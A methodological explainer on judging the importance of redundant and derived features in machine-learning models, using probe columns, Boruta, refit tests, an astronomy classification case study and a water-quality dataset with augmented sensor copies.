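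Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation instead of the standard error avoids the problem. In their data, each of the 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 reversed order in fewer than 5% of models. For pairs with a lower ratio, q, averaging over about 2.71/q² models reduces the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%. A mean difference of half a standard deviation therefore needs 11 models.

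The two controls are an exact copy of the suspect feature and a shuffled version of it, each added as an extra column. The copy shows how the method divides credit. Adding a copy of R to the running example lowers R's Shapley importance from 1 to 0.67, although R contains the same information as before. A drop like this means that low scores elsewhere in the ranking may also be due to shared credit.

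The shuffled column, or probe, shows what score a useless feature can get. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* describes a forest that predicted interest in apartment listings. The forest's default importance ranking placed a column of random numbers far above the number of bedrooms. The probe should be a shuffled copy of the suspect feature rather than arbitrary random numbers, because impurity importance favours columns with many distinct values.

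Probes are just as necessary for refits. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows in which x4 was pure noise. When they retrained a forest without x4, the feature still received a small positive score, with an adjusted p-value of about 10⁻³³. A likely reason is that going from four columns to three lowered the forest's default number of features to try at each split from two to one. Analysts should therefore compare the loss from removing a suspect feature with the loss from removing a probe, not with zero.

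Boruta, a feature-selection algorithm, turns the probe into a repeated test. In the version that *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (2026) used on gene data, each round adds a shuffled copy of every remaining feature and trains a forest of 300 trees. A feature scores a hit when its importance exceeds that of the best shuffled copy. After up to 50 rounds, a statistical test on the hits decides which features to confirm. Boruta is designed to keep redundant features. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) used a variant of it because other methods may keep one correlated indicator and discard the rest arbitrarily. In the running example, Boruta can separate R' from N but not from X1, so passing the test doesn't show whether R' is redundant.

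### From results to a reading

In this table, "high" and "loss" mean clearly more than the probe's result and more than the variation between seeds. "The rest of the group" means every member except the suspect feature.

| Feature alone | Without it | Without the rest of the group | Without the whole group | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | no loss | no loss | large loss | inherited signal, and the feature can replace its sources (R) |
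| high | no loss | some loss | large loss | inherited signal, but the sources hold more (R') |
| high | loss | any | large loss | information of its own, or a form the model needs |
| low | loss | large loss | large loss | suppressor, or part of an interaction |
| low | no loss | large loss | large loss | the sources matter, and the feature's rank is an artefact if it was meant to show signal (D') |
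| high | no loss | no loss | no loss | the group is incomplete, because other columns hold the same signal |
| low | no loss | no loss | no loss | the high rank is an artefact |

If shuffling the group's features together raises the error a lot but retraining without them raises it only slightly, the current model depends on the group, but a new model wouldn't have to.

### Stars, galaxies and quasars

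Sadeghi and Karami's November 2026 study of stars, galaxies and quasars (the bright centres of distant galaxies) includes several of these refits. It scores them by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines the share of its predicted members that are correct with the share of its actual members that the model identifies.

The table had 11 raw features: brightness in five optical bands (u, g, r, i and z) and four infrared bands (W1 to W4), redshift and apparent radius. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, on a logarithmic scale. Sadeghi and Karami computed another 14 features: 11 colours (differences between two magnitudes), the logarithm of the radius, compactness (roughly 1 divided by the radius) and surface brightness, which combines the radius with r.

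They ranked all 25 features by averaging four normalised scores: impurity importance, mutual information, an F-test and SHAP. Ten of the top twelve were computed features (seven colours and the three radius-based features), and the other two were redshift and the raw radius.

The formulas show which features are redundant with each other. Five of the top twelve are u−g, g−r, r−i, i−z and u−z, and the last is exactly the sum of the other four. The radius, its logarithm and compactness are interchangeable for a tree because each puts the objects in the same or the reverse order.

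The twelve features also determine most of the missing magnitudes. Surface brightness and radius together give r, the optical colours then give u, g, i and z, and r−W2 and W1−W2 give the first two infrared magnitudes. Only W3 and W4 can't be recovered. So the absence of raw magnitudes from the top of the ranking doesn't show that a classifier can do without them.

With redshift included, the 11 raw features scored 0.9830, matching the full set of 25. The best twelve features scored 0.9834, but that set came from the SHAP ranking alone. The twelve from the combined ranking scored 0.9828. Sadeghi and Karami treat differences under about 0.003 as no more than indicative, because their error bars don't include variation between training runs. By that standard, the computed features did not clearly improve the score.

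Without redshift, the computed features raised the score from 0.9507 to 0.9551. This gain of 0.0044 is above the threshold. Adding the features in groups shows where it came from.

| Features, without redshift | Number | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| raw | 10 | 0.9507 |
| raw and radius-based | 13 | 0.9492 |
| raw and infrared colours | 16 | 0.9520 |
| raw and optical colours | 15 | 0.9531 |
| raw and all colours | 21 | 0.9553 |
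| raw and all computed | 24 | 0.9551 |
| all computed, no raw | 14 | 0.9561 |

All of the gain came from colours, which make splitting easier for a tree but add no information. Repeating the comparison with smaller and larger training sets would show whether the advantage fades as the training set grows.

The 14-feature result can't support Sadeghi and Karami's conclusion that magnitudes aren't a hidden stand-in for redshift, because a model with surface brightness, radius and colours still has access to every magnitude.

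The infrared colour W1−W2, a standard marker of active galactic centres, ranked third. Removing it lowered the score by 0.0002 in the twelve-feature set (from 0.9828 to 0.9826) and by 0.0024 in the six-feature set (from 0.9787 to 0.9763). Sadeghi and Karami attribute the difference to r−W2, which contains some of the same infrared information and can replace W1−W2 in the larger set. Both losses are so small that even the twelvefold difference between them is only suggestive.

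Infrared data are still useful despite both results. In models without redshift, removing every infrared column lowered the score by 0.033, from 0.9561 to 0.9234. W1−W2 therefore looks like R' in the table of readings, a feature that represents a group that matters but that other members can largely replace.

The four ranking methods also disagreed about W1−W2. Over 30 resamples of the data, its average rank was 2nd by SHAP and 10th by the other three methods combined. The logarithm of the radius averaged 3rd by those three methods and 12th by SHAP, and its SHAP rank had a standard deviation of nearly nine places. This is expected when three versions of one column are available for the same splits.

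Joint shuffling gave much larger importance values than retraining. Redshift had a permutation importance of 0.53, but retraining without it lowered the score by only 0.029, because colours and size could supply most of the same information. The separate importances of the three versions of the radius added up to 0.0007, while their joint importance was 0.0021. Even the joint figure may be too low, because surface brightness also contains information about the radius and was not shuffled.

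Two further tests added estimates of redshift as new columns. One estimate was computed from the 14 existing computed features, and adding it raised or lowered the score by 0.0001, depending on the estimator. The other came from an outside catalogue that covered almost no stars or quasars. The score rose by 0.0155 when Sadeghi and Karami filled the gaps with the median, but by only 0.0059 when they used random draws from the galaxies' values. Most of the apparent gain came from missing entries, which revealed the class. A column with many missing values needs this random-fill control before anyone attributes a gain to its values.

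### Altered copies in a water-quality data set

*AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, October 2026) reported a case where the redundant columns were in the table by mistake. The first release of the paper's water-monitoring data had 28 inputs. Eight were original columns, and the other 20 were altered copies of four sensor readings, meant to add variety to the training data. Some copies had added noise ("jitter"), some were randomly rescaled by up to 10%, and others had values moved around in time.

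A random forest predicted three classes of water quality almost perfectly. In its SHAP ranking, five of the top nine columns were copies. The rescaled copy of temperature came third, ahead of the original gas and humidity readings. Neji and colleagues then added up the SHAP importance by source.

| Source | Original column | With its five copies | Share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature | 0.116 | 0.216 | 50.1% |
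| dissolved solids | 0.085 | 0.142 | 33.0% |
| gas resistance | 0.022 | 0.040 | 9.4% |
| humidity | 0.017 | 0.031 | 7.2% |

Copies took between 40% and 46% of each source's credit. The order within a group was unstable. When Neji and colleagues left out the artificially generated rows, the rescaled copy of temperature ranked first and the original ranked third. Temperature and dissolved solids remained the top two sources in every version of the analysis.

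The sizes of the shares are less reliable than their order. With the interventional version of SHAP, temperature and dissolved solids together received 86% of the credit with the copies present, but about 70% after Neji and colleagues removed the copies and retrained. A forest tries a random subset of columns at each split, so a source with six versions gets more chances to be used than a source with one. Summing by source combines the credit split among its versions, but it doesn't remove that advantage. A fair comparison between sources requires removing the copies and retraining.

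Removing the 20 copies lowered macro-F1 from 0.9961 to 0.9870, but this drop doesn't show that only the copies held some of the information about water. The sensors took a reading every second or two, and a random split put nearly identical neighbouring readings into the training and test sets. Even a copy with its values moved in time can then help a model identify when a reading was taken. This may be why a temperature copy whose four time segments had been shuffled ranked ninth. In time series, a probe needs its rows shuffled individually, and the test period should come after the training period.

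A larger problem was that the label was a fixed rule applied to the eight original columns, so the forest only had to reconstruct that rule. The group refit was impossible because removing those columns and their copies left nothing to train on. On a later release without the copies, the same kind of forest scored 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when predicting a later period. The credit by source correctly described which inputs the model used but was not evidence of what determines water quality.

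### What to do with the result

If the purpose is to explain a model, the explanation should give the group's joint importance and list its members. Caraker and colleagues recommend also stating how often retraining reverses the members' order, and calling them interchangeable contributors. That wording suits near-copies but not a sum and its sources, because R alone explains twice as much as X1 alone. For a sum and its sources, the explanation should include the formula and the results of the refits.

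An analyst who wants to use fewer columns can drop one redundant feature at a time, choosing each by its measurement cost, and retrain after each step until the loss in performance exceeds the variation between seeds. Dropping a computed column saves no measurement if its sources have to stay. If R can replace several expensive sources and can be measured directly, it is better to drop the sources. With redshift available, the astronomers could have dropped all 14 computed features.

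A redundant feature is worth keeping if it improves predictions on validation data, even though it holds no new information. Colours are a good example when redshift is missing, since they take almost no computation. A second, independent sensor can also be worth keeping as a backup, unlike a computed column, which fails when its sources fail.

None of these tests can support a causal claim. They remove or shuffle columns in a table, but don't change the quantities themselves in the world, and Burk and colleagues warn that feature importance doesn't imply a causal effect. A feature's importance may also not carry over to another data set. Redshift came first in Sadeghi and Karami's ranking, but their survey contained few distant galaxies, so the model learned to treat a high redshift as a sign of a quasar. When they applied a model that used redshift to a second survey, it classified all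 2,070 galaxies with redshifts between 1.5 and 2 as quasars.
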